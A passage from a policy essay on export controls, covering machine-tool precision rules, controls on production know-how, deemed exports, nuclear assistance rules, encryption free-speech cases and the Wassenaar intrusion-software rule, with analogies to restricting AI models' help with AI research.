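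Another weakness of accuracy as a criterion is that an owner can measure a steady error and correct it in software, but can't do this for random scatter. If the owners of A and B completely removed the machines' steady errors, A's accuracy under the 1997 method would improve to 4 microns and B's to 2. B would then be the better machine despite having looked worse on paper, whereas a ranking by repeatability would have put B first from the start.

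Wassenaar's members have since replaced accuracy with repeatability in one direction, and they apply it to five-axis machines as well, so the number of axes alone no longer determines whether a machine is controlled. The switch to repeatability makes sense because software can correct inaccuracy. Rule-makers also had to account for how common five-axis machines had become. Watts and colleagues recommended adding a precision limit because a rule based only on the number of axes restricted many machines that China could already make.

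Neither measure shows how accurately a five-axis machine moves its axes together. ISO's *Test code for machine tools* (2006), a later edition that ISO has since withdrawn, covers tests of individual axes and does not apply when several are tested at once. Most manufacturers in the Commerce Department's survey, and the US standards institute, preferred volumetric accuracy, which measures the error at any point in the working space. No standard for it was widely used, so the department used the simpler figure instead.

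### New suppliers

The 2009 assessment also examined foreign availability. To establish it under US regulations, officials must show that restricted countries can obtain the item from a non-US source, at comparable quality and in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective. Watts and colleagues counted 45 companies producing 183 models of five-axis mills and similar machines in five countries to which exports needed a US licence. Taiwan had 22 of the companies, China had 20, and Brazil, India and Russia had one each. They concluded that the control on such machines was ineffective for China and Taiwan, but they had too little evidence to conclude the same for five-axis grinding machines.

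The study's finding on quality is its weakest. For small machines, Chinese makers quoted accuracies of 8 to 12 microns under ISO 230-2, while the best American machines achieved 3. Only 23 of the 112 Chinese models came with both an accuracy figure and a named standard. The American machine-tool association, which wanted looser controls, had supplied some of the data that prompted the study. The evidence shows that China could make five-axis machines of moderate precision in quantity, but not that it could match the best foreign ones. The department therefore proposed easier exports only for machines "of certain precision accuracies".

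American Machinist's *We told you so* (2009) concluded more broadly that US controls were increasingly irrelevant to what China could acquire, noting that the United States made only six percent of the world's machine tools. Like the association, the trade magazine spoke for companies that wanted to sell more, but the licensing figures partly support its conclusion. Between 2001 and 2007 the department approved 184 of 217 applications to export five-axis machines and denied three. It returned most of the others because they were missing information.

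Licensing delays limited American sales more than refusals did. American exporters waited about three and a half months on average for a licence to sell to China, while Swiss exporters waited two to four weeks. Of the 515 five-axis machines that American companies exported between 2005 and 2007, 12 went to China. US manufacturers estimated that export controls had cost them $95.8 million in sales between 2005 and 2008, though a single company accounted for $65 million of that. German and French manufacturers often made the sale instead. Germany and France also belong to Wassenaar and have comparable rules, but they issued licences faster.

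Chinese companies had also learned from the foreign manufacturers whose lead the controls were meant to protect. Dalian Machine Tool Group bought 70 percent of Zimmermann, a German maker of five-axis machines, in 2005, and formed partnerships with German and Japanese companies. Other foreign manufacturers built factories in China, where local engineers could learn their methods. Requiring an export licence for each machine does little to stop this kind of learning, which controls on production know-how address more directly.

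Restricting the controller may have worked better than restricting the whole machine. In 2009, Western and Chinese makers most often used the same controller, the Siemens 840D, and the department knew of no limits on re-exporting a Chinese machine that contained it. But several Chinese companies were by then producing their own five-axis controllers, so the chance to restrict them was also shrinking.

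### Servicing as a means of control

The buyer of a large machine tool depends on its maker for parts and repairs long after the sale. The Soviet contract with Toshiba included five years of service and spare parts, and Japanese and Norwegian engineers travelled to the Soviet Union six times in eighteen months to install the first four mills. When Soviet engineers complained about faults, Toshiba Machine had to send new cutter heads and modified software. These were the shipments that prosecutors could still charge in 1988. After the exposure, Japan prohibited the company from supplying parts or repairs, and Norway ended Kongsberg's technical support. The governments could not get the machines back, but they could make them harder to keep running. An AI developer has no similar leverage once its model has given a rival correct training code, because the code will keep working without the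 developer's support.

By 2007 Mori Seiki, Mazak, Okuma and other manufacturers had fitted machine tools with devices that disable them if someone moves them from where they were installed. Such a device might have prevented the diversion of the McDonnell Douglas tools to the missile plant, but it would not have stopped Toshiba, whose machines went to Leningrad as planned. Some makers can also see over the internet what their customers are cutting, which gives them evidence of actual use that no licence application can provide. But a weapons factory can disconnect its machines, and most of the US government users in the department's survey had disconnected theirs for security.

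All these measures work only if the buyer still needs a foreign supplier. By 2008 a trade consultancy in Beijing was reporting that Chinese military and space manufacturers had switched entirely to Chinese machine tools for national security reasons. One domestic maker, Jinan No. 2, had already sold a five-axis mill to the academy that develops China's launch vehicles.

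## Controls on production know-how

Since the 1970s, some American officials and executives have argued that governments should control the know-how for making products such as machine tools more tightly than the products themselves. Such controls are the closest precedent for restricting an AI model's engineering advice.

### The Bucy report

The best-known argument for controlling production know-how is in the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976). Fred Bucy, an executive vice president of the chipmaker Texas Instruments, led the task force that wrote it for the Pentagon. Its four subcommittees studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices such as computer chips, and all of them concluded that design and manufacturing know-how mattered far more than products. A country that learns to make jet engines, rather than just buying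 one, can build more and improve the design. A government also can't take know-how back after releasing it.

The task force wanted the tightest controls on detailed design and manufacturing instructions, on "keystone" equipment, and on products that came with sophisticated operating or maintenance instructions. Keystone equipment is the one specialized machine that a production line needs alongside its general-purpose equipment.

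The task force also ranked 17 ways of transferring technology by how well they work. The most effective were complete "turnkey" factories, licences with extensive teaching, and joint ventures. The least effective were sales literature, trade exhibits, and product sales without technical data. Transfers worked better when the supplier helped more actively. In an effective transfer, the recipient asks for specific information, tries it, and returns with new questions, usually for several years. An engineer who works through a problem with an AI assistant does much the same thing, but faster. The task force thought that taking a finished product apart rarely revealed how to manufacture it.

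Active help works only if the recipient has a clear goal, competent engineers, and the necessary parts and equipment. The task force believed that the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had all of these. A well-staffed AI company has them too, so it can probably make better use of expert advice than a beginner.

The task force rejected promises about end use as a way to control know-how, because engineers who learn a process for civilian work can apply it to weapons. The United States had already licensed technology for a factory on the Kama River on the understanding that it would make civilian trucks. According to *The Critical Technologies Approach* (Fogleman and Viator, 1990), Congress heard reports in 1979 that Soviet military units were using the trucks.

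In return for tighter control of know-how, the task force wanted faster approval of ordinary product sales. The licensing office received more than 200 applications a day and seemed to give product sales as much attention as factory-building contracts. The task force would also have allowed some exports of small improvements, which a rival would soon make anyway, but denied exports of large advances that could preserve a long lead.

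Bucy's proposals suited his employer, Texas Instruments. Fogleman and Viator don't question his sincerity, but they argue that he saw the country's interests and the company's as the same. He had told Congress that in high-technology industries the only adequate payment for know-how was market share. Critics of Anthropic's restriction on AI research suspect a similar mixture of motives. But the task force found that companies' commercial interests didn't reliably keep know-how at home. In three of the four industries, some companies had sold know-how that their competitors considered proprietary.

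Cooperation with allies was also difficult because some members of CoCom, the Western export-control group, had laws that covered products but not technical data. The task force therefore recommended that the United States keep its most critical know-how at home instead of relying on its allies to protect it.

### The Militarily Critical Technologies List

The Defense Department had to decide which know-how was critical. It began with about 800 suggestions from the military services, and by 1978 it had a working list of 138 technologies that took up less than three pages. That year it had to apply the list to Dresser Industries, a Dallas company that wanted to build a factory in the Soviet Union to make oil-drilling bits.

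The unpublished instructions for making the drill bits needed a licence at the time, though the bits did not. The Defense Department found that the technology was not on its critical list and approved the sale. After public criticism, it asked Bucy to review the case, and he recommended refusal. The department then recommended suspending the licence, but President Carter allowed the sale. A congressional committee sided with Bucy, reasoning that more oil would strengthen the Soviet economy and therefore the Soviet military, an argument that would make almost any useful technology critical.

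Congress wrote Bucy's approach into the Export Administration Act of 1979. The Act required the Secretary of Defense to develop a list of militarily critical technologies, and it used the task force's categories almost word for word. The US Code's *National security controls* (2015), which contains the amended text, requires the list to be "sufficiently specific" to guide any licensing official. It limits the list to technologies that the controlled countries neither have nor can get elsewhere, and calls for reduced controls on the resulting products in return.

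The list grew quickly, and by 1982 the classified version had over 700 pages, with another 10,000 pages of supporting documents. Fogleman and Viator quote a congressional analyst who found it difficult to name any technology without military relevance, and they report that the list was said to include cigar-making machines. Exporters could not read any of the list until the Defense Department released a public version in November 1984 (Halloran, 1984, *U.S. Lists Technology Export Curbs*). The 1986 public edition had only 243 pages, so an official could still refuse a licence because of details the applicant could not see.

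The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found in *Defense Technologies* (2006) that export officials hardly used the list. The Commerce Department didn't consult it, and neither did the Pentagon's own export-control agency, which considered it too broad and out of date. The Air Force had told its staff in 1996 not to use it for export decisions, and that instruction was still in force.

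Nine of the list's 20 sections hadn't been updated in ten years, although the goal was to revise each one every four years. More than a third of the reviewers said they lacked the expertise to validate updates, and a quarter didn't review them at all. Programme officials took the lack of comments as agreement and as a sign that the process was working well.

The Pentagon doubled the programme's budget to $4 million and updated every section at least once, but it later cut the funding, and updates stopped in 2011. GAO's *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013) reported that the list had grown to more than 500 data sheets and that licensing officials still weren't using it. They preferred to ask engineers, who knew more about fast-moving fields than a reference work could include. The Pentagon's export-control agency had 50 engineers of its own and an informal network of others. The DoD Inspector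 General (2016) found that the Pentagon was instead using the government's existing export-control lists as its technical references, including the one that the critical technologies list was meant to improve.

An official from the list programme warned GAO that informal advice from experts leaves no record for later decisions and no assurance that another expert would give the same answer. A written list is more consistent, but only if someone keeps it current and it is specific enough to decide individual cases. AI developers face the same choice between a list and expert advice when they decide which research tasks to restrict, and their field changes faster than most fields on the Pentagon's list.

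### When is technology "required"?

The rules that exporters must follow are more precise. They cover dual-use items and related information. The Bureau of Industry and Security's current *Definitions of Terms* defines "technology" as information necessary for activities such as the "development", "production" or "use" of an item. This information can take almost any form, including a drawing, a conversation or what a visitor sees on a factory tour.

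"Development" covers the stages before serial production, such as design, prototypes and pilot production. "Production" covers everything from product engineering to assembly, testing and quality control. "Use" covers operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing.

A further test narrows these definitions, which would otherwise cover most of what an engineering degree teaches. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Technology and Software Notes*, the rules control technology that is "required" for the development, production or use of an item on the control list. Technology counts as required only if it is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching or exceeding the controlled performance level.

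The official example is a product that needs a licence if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. Technologies A, B and C can produce a version that runs at up to 399 megahertz, and adding D and E raises the speed to 400 or more. Only D and E count as required technology, even though nobody could make the faster product without A, B and C.

Advice about making a milling machine can illustrate the test. Suppose a mill needs a licence if its repeatability is 1 micron or better, and a factory's current mills achieve 1.6 microns. A consultant offers two pieces of advice. The general advice is to keep the workshop at a steady temperature, which improves repeatability by 0.3 microns. The specific advice is a procedure, used only by makers of very precise mills, for matching and tightening the bearings. It improves repeatability by 0.5 microns.

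| Advice the factory follows | Resulting repeatability | Does the finished mill need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.6 microns | No |
| Steady temperature | 1.3 microns | No |
| Bearing procedure | 1.1 microns | No |
| Both | 0.8 microns | Yes |

The temperature advice is probably not required technology, because makers of ordinary mills follow it too. The bearing procedure probably is, because it lets a well-run factory get past the limit. The procedure also remains controlled if the factory uses it on a cheaper mill whose other parts limit it to 2 microns, because the rule applies to the information, not just to the product made with it.

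The hypothetical case is less clear-cut than the official one because neither piece of advice crosses the limit alone. If the factory had learned the bearing procedure first, the temperature advice would have been the last step needed to reach 0.8 microns. The word "peculiarly" separates the two, but to apply it, an official has to know what ordinary factories already do, and experts could disagree about that even if they agreed on every measurement.

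A similar test for AI would handle the missing all-reduce fairly well. Engineers need that operation for small models as well as the largest ones, so advice about it would not be peculiarly responsible for frontier performance. A method that helps only with the largest and most capable models might be. But the test works best with a numerical limit on the product, and governments would first have to choose one for AI models. When a control-list entry has no number, the rules use the item's listed characteristics instead. For an aircraft designed "for military use", the rules cover any technology peculiar to making it military, however minor.

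The rules also have a category, "build-to-print" technology, for production information that conveys very little expertise. It is enough for a capable factory to make a part from drawings, but it doesn't reveal the design methods or detailed manufacturing know-how behind them. This resembles the difference between an AI model that supplies finished code and one that explains how to design it. The comparison is imperfect, because a skilled engineer can usually learn a good deal from working code.

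### Deemed exports and the word "and"

Under the "deemed export" rule, an American who reveals controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's country. The 1990 regulations already counted conversations within the United States and foreign visitors' inspections of equipment as possible exports. The current rule also covers source code, the human-readable form of a program. It generally determines a person's country by their most recent citizenship or permanent residency, and it does not apply to permanent residents of the United States.

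This is an end-user control on knowledge, and it depends on employers and universities, which usually know the nationalities of their staff and students. An AI company that sells subscriptions online knows much less about its users.

The rule made the definition of "use" important to universities. Suppose a technician teaches a Chinese doctoral student to run a laboratory's controlled milling machine, but not to install, overhaul or refurbish it. If "use" means all six activities, the lesson does not release controlled "use" technology. If any one of the six is enough, the university may need a licence for the lesson.

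The Commerce Department's inspector general proposed the broader reading in March 2004, recommending that "or" replace "and" because of concern that foreign nationals could learn a great deal about sensitive equipment without a licence. The inspector general also proposed considering a person's country of birth. An engineer born in Iran who had become a Canadian citizen would have counted as Iranian for some purposes.

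The department asked for public comments in 2005 and received about 300, many of them from universities and companies. Universities objected that they would have to work out the export classification of laboratory equipment and check who was using it. They expected to need licences for routine teaching and feared delays would drive away foreign students and researchers. They doubted the change would improve security much, since many of the operating manuals were public. They also objected that the country-of-birth rule would treat people as suspect because of a citizenship they might have given up decades earlier.

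In May 2006 the department dropped both proposals. It kept "and", and confirmed that technology had to cover all six activities to count as "use" technology. The definition still has that wording, but a note now adds that an entry on the control list can name only some of the activities, in which case it covers only those. Some entries for military items do this and join the activities with "or", so repair instructions alone can need a licence. The department can therefore apply the stricter reading to selected items, such as fighter aircraft, without also applying it to equipment in every university workshop.

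Neither word works well in general. With "and", a supplier can teach five of the six activities without releasing "use" technology, while with "or", a short lesson on a single machine may be enough to release it. A limit on AI research help would have the same problem, because users ask for help in small pieces. If the limit covered only help with a whole pretraining pipeline, a rival could ask about one part at a time, but if it covered help with any part, it would also cover helping the doctoral student with the missing all-reduce.

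### Fundamental research

Universities already had an exemption by the time of this dispute. In the early 1980s, the Defense Department and other agencies had tried to restrict unclassified scientific conferences and publications. The National Academy of Sciences asked a panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to examine the conflict.

The panel reported in 1982 that the Soviet Union was acquiring a lot of American technology, but that universities and open scientific communication accounted for very little of the resulting damage. It argued that the United States gained more security from the achievements of open research than from secrecy. It said that most university research should be free of restrictions and that the government should classify the work that needed protection.

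The panel allowed for a small grey area in which limits short of classification might make sense. To fall within it, a technology had to be developing quickly, with little time between a scientific result and its application. It also had to have direct military uses, or dual uses that involved production techniques. Its transfer had to give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term, and the United States had to be the only source, apart from friendly countries with equally secure controls. Much current AI research would meet the condition about speed, but far less would meet the one about other sources, because capable Chinese models are free to download.

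President Reagan adopted the panel's general approach in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as distinct from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production. The government was to leave the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and to classify them where national security required control.

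The Commerce Department wrote a similar exemption into its regulations in the late 1980s. Under the version it proposed in 1986, scientists would lose the exemption if they accepted national security limits on publishing their results or on sharing them with foreigners. Fogleman and Viator concluded in 1990 that agencies were defining their powers more narrowly and that public confrontations with scientists seemed to be over. They still worried that the remaining controls could discourage research, because a scientist who can't tell whether a result is controlled may decide not to discuss it.

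The exemption depends on whether the research is open, not on how dangerous it is. A professor and a foreign student who develop the precise bearing procedure can discuss it freely if they intend to publish it, but the professor may need a licence for the same discussion if a company pays for the work and insists on secrecy. The exemption covers only the results of research, so a company that shares its own controlled know-how with the laboratory may still need a licence.

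This makes the rule fairly easy to apply, since an enforcer can check whether researchers have agreed to restrictions on publication. But the rule would suit AI poorly. It would protect the Swiss universities that published their methods for training Apertus, but not company safety researchers who keep a dangerous finding private. It might also protect a team that planned to publish a powerful model with weak safeguards. The Corson panel could accept openness because it had found that open research did little harm, and that finding might not hold for some AI models.

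### Nuclear assistance

American nuclear law restricts assistance more directly. Under the Atomic Energy Act, Americans need government permission to take part, even indirectly, in producing special nuclear material abroad. This material is plutonium and certain kinds of uranium. Since reactors produce plutonium, the law covers help with civilian nuclear power. The Department of Energy's Part 810 regulations set out how to get permission. They apply to technology transfers as well as assistance such as training, instruction and consulting.

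The regulations authorise named activities and destinations. The department gives general permission for most help with civilian reactors in countries on a published list, and companies must report that work. For countries not on the list, including China, a company must apply for specific permission. Help with the most sensitive processes, such as enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from used fuel, generally needs specific permission even for countries on the list. Public information and the results of fundamental research are exempt.

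Before 2015 the regulations listed the countries for which a company needed specific permission. The department reversed the list, so a company now needs specific permission for every country except those that officials have approved. This is safer when a new nuclear programme appears, but it burdens harmless work in any country not yet approved.

The case of Allen Ho, an American nuclear engineer, shows how prosecutors can enforce such a rule. Ho recruited American experts to help a Chinese state-owned nuclear power company with reactor technology, without the department's permission. He pleaded guilty in January 2017 and received a two-year prison sentence. The work concerned civilian power, and prosecutors did not have to show that it had contributed to a weapon, because the offence was giving the help without authorisation.

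Part 810 avoids some of the difficulties with "required" technology because the government can approve a whole project, with a named recipient and purpose, before the help begins. Since 2022, US rules have also restricted the help Americans can give to advanced chipmaking in China. Advance approval suits nuclear work because relatively few people have the expertise, and projects last for months or years and leave a record of contracts and payments. An AI model answers strangers within seconds, so although a developer could require advance approval for a few large customers, it could not do so for every question about training code.

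### Encryption and free speech

The First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction, also limits American controls on know-how. Fogleman and Viator thought in 1990 that the controls on scientific information were constitutional, but two later disputes about encryption made that less certain.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code with an explanation. In the early 1990s the State Department, which then treated encryption software as a munition, told him he would need a licence. He sued. The government argued that it was regulating what the code could do, not the ideas in it, because a computer can run source code once another program has translated it.

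In May 1999, a federal appeals panel ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. It also held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint (a requirement for official permission before speaking), because officials had too much discretion and applicants had no adequate way to challenge a refusal in court. But the full appeals court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the decision. The government then greatly relaxed its encryption rules, and a court dismissed the case in 2003 without a final ruling on the old rules.

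Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department, which had by then taken over most encryption controls, told him that a printed book chapter containing such code needed no licence but that an electronic copy of the code did. This distinction did little to stop a determined reader from getting the code into electronic form. In 1997, supporters of the encryption program PGP exported its source code as printed books, which volunteers in Europe scanned back into computers.

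A trial court ruled against Junger, but in April 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. The court said the government could still regulate code if its interest was strong enough, and that the code's practical function was relevant to that question. It did not decide whether the export rules were unconstitutional, and sent the case back for reconsideration under the relaxed rules.

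The encryption rules of the 1990s also restricted technical assistance to foreigners who were developing encryption products abroad. Under these rules, teaching or discussing cryptography, even with foreigners present, did not by itself show an intent to give such assistance. Because the distinction depended on purpose, a lecturer could explain a cipher to a class that included foreign students, but a consultant needed a licence to give the same explanation to help a foreign company build a product.

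These cases would matter if a government prohibited people from publishing training code or explaining how to pretrain a model. It is less clear how they would apply to answers that an AI model generates for a particular customer. They don't prevent a private company from restricting its own model, because the First Amendment limits only the government. Anthropic can therefore have its models refuse to explain a technique, even though the US government might not be able to stop a professor from publishing the same explanation.

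## The export rule on intrusion software

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on machine tools and other dual-use goods, added commercial hacking tools to their common list. They wanted to keep companies from selling surveillance software to governments that spy on dissidents. But their wording also covered much of the work that protects computers against such software, and the United States version didn't take effect until March 2022.

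According to Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, the Arab Spring revealed that repressive governments were using Western software to watch activists. Campaigners pressed the British government to act, and Britain and France negotiated the new controls, which were the first attempt by an international export-control group to regulate offensive software. Kevin Wolf, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the intended targets included Hacking Team in Italy, Gamma/FinFisher in Germany and Vupen in France (*Statement of Kevin J. Wolf*, 2016).

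### The definition, clause by clause

The 2013 text defines "intrusion software" by what a program does, and the Federal Register (2015), the US government's official journal, prints the definition in full. The text doesn't use the words "vulnerability", meaning a flaw that an attacker could use to get into a computer, or "exploit", meaning code that takes advantage of such a flaw.

To count as intrusion software, a program must be designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus products and firewalls, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures, which are features that help the device run code safely. It must also extract or change data on the device, or alter the normal running of another program so that outside instructions can run. A note excludes a few kinds of software, including debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copy protection and programs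 for tracking lost equipment.

Wassenaar's members controlled the means of making and using intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. Wolf explains that controlling the software itself might have made an exporter of anyone who forwarded an email from an infected computer. One set of entries covered systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. Another covered the technology for developing it, meaning unpublished technical know-how. If a police force bought a surveillance product, the program hidden on a suspect's phone would not be controlled, but the console that officers used to direct it would need an export licence.

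The definition has no clause about consent. Antivirus software and spyware may both work around a device's protections, read its data and change how other programs run. The main difference is that the owner wanted the antivirus software. In a critique of the 2013 wording, Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) cite Detours, a Microsoft library that intercepts the normal running of programs. Engineers use it to monitor, debug and patch software. The first personal firewall for Windows installed itself in much the same way. The researchers object that the definition equates a technique with one of its uses, and that a short list of excluded products can't correct this.

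Leaving intrusion software itself uncontrolled helped less than the negotiators had hoped. Engineers build, test and repair nearly everything with other software. If an ordinary security product counts as intrusion software, the tools for developing it may need a licence even though the product doesn't. Researchers also learn about flaws by exchanging the tools that find them, so the freedom to exchange samples of malicious code isn't enough.

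Bratus and colleagues proposed to control "exfiltration software" instead, meaning roughly software that sends out data without informed permission from the data's creator or from a user or administrator of the system. This is much closer to the harm, since surveillance from a distance requires someone to receive the data. The definition would not cover software that only destroys data, though that may not matter for a rule about surveillance. A more serious gap is that an administrator's permission is enough, so a state body that runs its own network could spy on the people who use it. In a later note, *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, Bratus (2015) accepts that judging a technology without judging anyone's intent is appealing, but argues that this fails for software.

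### How the rule reached defensive work

The Commerce Department normally adopts Wassenaar's changes as final rules. While drafting this rule, officials began to worry that the entry on technology could harm US cyberdefence, so in May 2015 they took the unprecedented step of publishing it as a proposal and asking for comments.

The proposal would have required exporters to get a licence for every country except Canada, with almost no exceptions. The department acknowledged that the entries covered penetration-testing products, which companies use to find weak points by attacking their own networks. It also interpreted "technology" to include proprietary research on vulnerabilities. By default, it would have refused licences for anything that had or supported "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws that nobody has yet fixed, or "rootkits", which run hidden beneath the programs a user sees.

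The department was partly responsible for this. The digital-rights group EFF argued that the proposal went much further than Wassenaar required, and further than the British version, which did not affect vulnerability reporting. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* also found that the American text lacked clear protection for research. This is a useful check on the industry's complaints because the group had campaigned for controls on surveillance technology.

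The docket page for the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) shows 264 comments, and the department later put the number at almost 300. Wolf described virtually all of them as negative. Commenters mainly objected that the definition was too broad and technically wrong, that the licensing burden would fall on legitimate security work, and that the control on technology could cripple research.

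Google's comment had the largest estimate of licences needed. Martin and Willis (2015), who summarised it for the company, expected Google to need thousands, and maybe tens of thousands. Google's staff discuss flaws by email, in bug trackers, by instant message and in person, and any of these discussions could count as an export if a colleague was abroad or a foreign national. The department had said that information about a vulnerability and its causes would not need a licence. Google thought it sometimes would, because a useful report often explains how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

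Bratus (2015) told the department that the rule would also directly affect academic research. Published information was exempt, but private communication between researchers was not. A researcher could therefore have published the details of a dangerous flaw without a licence, but might have needed one to tell the manufacturer privately first, even though a security agency would generally prefer private disclosure.

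Companies gave more detail at a congressional hearing in January 2016. *Testimony for the Record* (Mulholland, 2016) describes a flaw in VMware software found by a researcher in Poland who worked for a Dutch company. VMware's response managers were in the United States and Canada, and the team that wrote the fix was in India. Mulholland counted four transfers that would each have needed a licence: from Poland to the Netherlands, from Poland to the United States, from the Netherlands to the United States, and from the United States to India. VMware would have needed several more licences before its foreign engineers in the United States could read the report of the flaw.

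VMware also used exploits to train its engineers around the world, so it could have needed a licence for security training. In 2014 its staff found that a widely used test wrongly reported vulnerable servers as safe, and they released a corrected version within hours. The corrected test was in effect a harmless exploit. Mulholland expected that getting a licence could have taken many days, during which customers would have kept trusting the faulty result.

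These companies had a commercial interest in lighter regulation, and they were predicting the effects of a rule that never came into force. Mulholland thought the Polish researcher would probably not have reported the flaw. Yet the European Union had added the 2013 controls to its own list by 2015, and European researchers were still sending VMware their findings that year. European authorities may have read the controls more narrowly, or the researchers may not have known about them. Either way, the controls' effect on research seems to have depended heavily on how each government applied them. The American version was unusually broad, so the complaints about it still seem largely justified.

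### Renegotiation and the 2017 exemptions

The department could have kept Wassenaar's wording and added its own exceptions, but Symantec, a large security company, argued that this would not work. McGuire (2016), in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, says that the core problem was the user's intent, which no technical definition or product list could settle, and that the State Department had repeatedly refused to reopen that question. McGuire also knew of no American security company that the negotiators consulted while drafting the 2013 text. A group of 125 members of Congress had asked the administration in December 2015 to renegotiate the control or revise it heavily.

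In March 2016 the commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, announced that the United States would try to remove the intrusion-software controls altogether. The other members had little reason to agree. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who advised the American delegation, wrote in The Hill that they had all already put the controls into their own regulations. The talks that year failed, although the delegation had brought technical experts. A year later, the members accepted narrower wording.

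The 2017 text changed "operation" of and "communication with" intrusion software to "command and control" of it. It excluded software that only provides basic updates authorised by the owner or administrator. It also exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means finding a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. Incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it.

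| Activity | Under the 2013 wording | Under the 2017 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a flaw privately to the people who will fix it | Could need a licence | Exempt |
| Sharing technical details with a team that is responding to an attack | Could need a licence | Exempt |
| Using a recovery tool that communicates with malicious software to remove it | Could need a licence | Probably not covered |
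| Teaching engineers abroad how unpublished exploits work | Could need a licence | Could still need one |
| Sending a penetration-testing tool abroad | Could need a licence | Could still need one |

The VMware report from Poland is now a fairly easy case, because everyone who handled it was helping to fix the flaw. General training is harder to classify, because the engineers on a course may not be fixing a particular flaw. The exemption also covers only technology, so it does not apply to penetration-testing tools, which are software. The revised entries still control software specially designed to generate or deliver intrusion software.

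CyberScoop reported Moussouris's view that researchers doing this work would no longer have to worry about needing a licence. Hinck was more cautious, because the members had left the definition of intrusion software as broad as before. It was unclear what would happen to legitimate security tools that served neither exempt activity. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) also concluded that many difficult definitional problems remained.

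The exemptions succeeded where the definition had failed because practitioners could describe their own work better than anyone could describe a dangerous program. A security team knows whether it is reporting a flaw, and an official can check who received the report. A restriction on AI research help could use similar exemptions in some cases. An engineer who reports the missing all-reduce to the maintainers of a public training framework is doing much the same thing as someone disclosing a vulnerability, and so is a researcher who tells a developer that its safeguards have failed. Such exemptions would be less help to AI safety researchers who complain that a restriction covers their experiments, because someone who studies a model's refusals by removing them may have nobody to report to.

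### The 2021 rule and its license exception

The Commerce Department published its new version of the rule, *Information Security Controls* (2021), in the Federal Register in October 2021, and the rule took effect on 7 March 2022. The department adopted the 2017 wording and added a license exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets qualifying exporters send controlled items abroad without applying for a license.

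Whether an exporter can use ACE depends on the country, the recipient and the use. ACE is never available for a few countries under the tightest American restrictions, such as Iran. It generally excludes government users in a longer list of countries that includes China and Russia. It also excludes most private users in the countries of greatest concern on that list, with exceptions for banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies, and for items sent for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. ACE is unavailable anywhere if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without authorisation from its owner or administrator.

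In the illustration below, an American company wants to export a penetration-testing tool that falls under the new entries.

| Recipient and use | Can the company use ACE? |
|---|---|
| A German security firm, to test a client's network with the client's consent | Yes |
| German police, to search a suspect's phone secretly | No, if the company has reason to know about this use |
| A privately owned bank in China, to test its own network | Yes |
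| A software company in China, for general staff training | Probably not |
| A Chinese government agency, to test its own network | No |

The tool is the same in every row, so its technical properties no longer decide the outcome. The German police and the German security firm differ only in whether they have the owner's consent. Bratus and colleagues had wanted to include permission in the definition. The department put it in the license exception instead, where it depends on what the exporter knows about the customer.

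DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) calls ACE "highly fact-specific" and argues that this limits its usefulness to a narrow set of exports. The department expected only about 170 new licence applications a year, 50 of them under the newly created entries. Google had predicted that it alone would need thousands under the 2015 proposal. The forecasts concern different rules, but the gap is too large to dismiss as exaggeration by Google.

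The department also estimated the annual paperwork cost at $2,520, which is 84 hours at $30 an hour. This covers only the time needed to fill in applications, so it excludes the time a company spends with its lawyers before finding that it doesn't need a licence. One commenter called the estimate far too low, but nobody supplied a better one.

### What the new wording solved and what it moved

The 2021 rule drew 12 comments. The comment period was shorter than in 2015, and some people may have been tired of the subject, but a rule that still threatened ordinary bug reports would surely have drawn more. The exemptions had fixed the most damaging problem, and the phrase "command and control" had excluded many defensive products that merely interact with malicious software.

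Most of the remaining complaints concerned which people and organisations the rule covered, and the department replied to them in the final version of the rule (Federal Register, 2022). One company warned that it would have to check whether independent researchers had links to a government before discussing flaws with them, and that this would discourage cooperation across borders. The department agreed that exporters would sometimes have to check, but kept the requirement because a foreign government could otherwise obtain the tools through someone acting for it. Commenters also found the original definition of government users vague and thought it overlapped with the list of favoured users. A state-owned hospital, for instance, could seem to belong in both. In response, the department added a detailed list of the bodies that count as government users.

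Commenters also asked when an exporter has "reason to know" that a customer will misuse a tool. The department pointed to its general guidance on knowing one's customer and declined to write specific guidance for this industry. A seller of surveillance software that has a few government clients on long contracts can reasonably learn how they intend to use it. A small company that sells testing tools online knows much less about its customers, and an AI developer with millions of anonymous users would know even less.

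Other commenters wanted wider exemptions because researchers also share information to prevent future attacks or study attackers' methods, even when there is no particular flaw to fix. The department refused to change the text. It replied that the control did not cover many of these activities and promised to explain this in a published FAQ. The FAQ may reassure a company with export lawyers, but an independent researcher is less likely to find it or feel safe relying on it.

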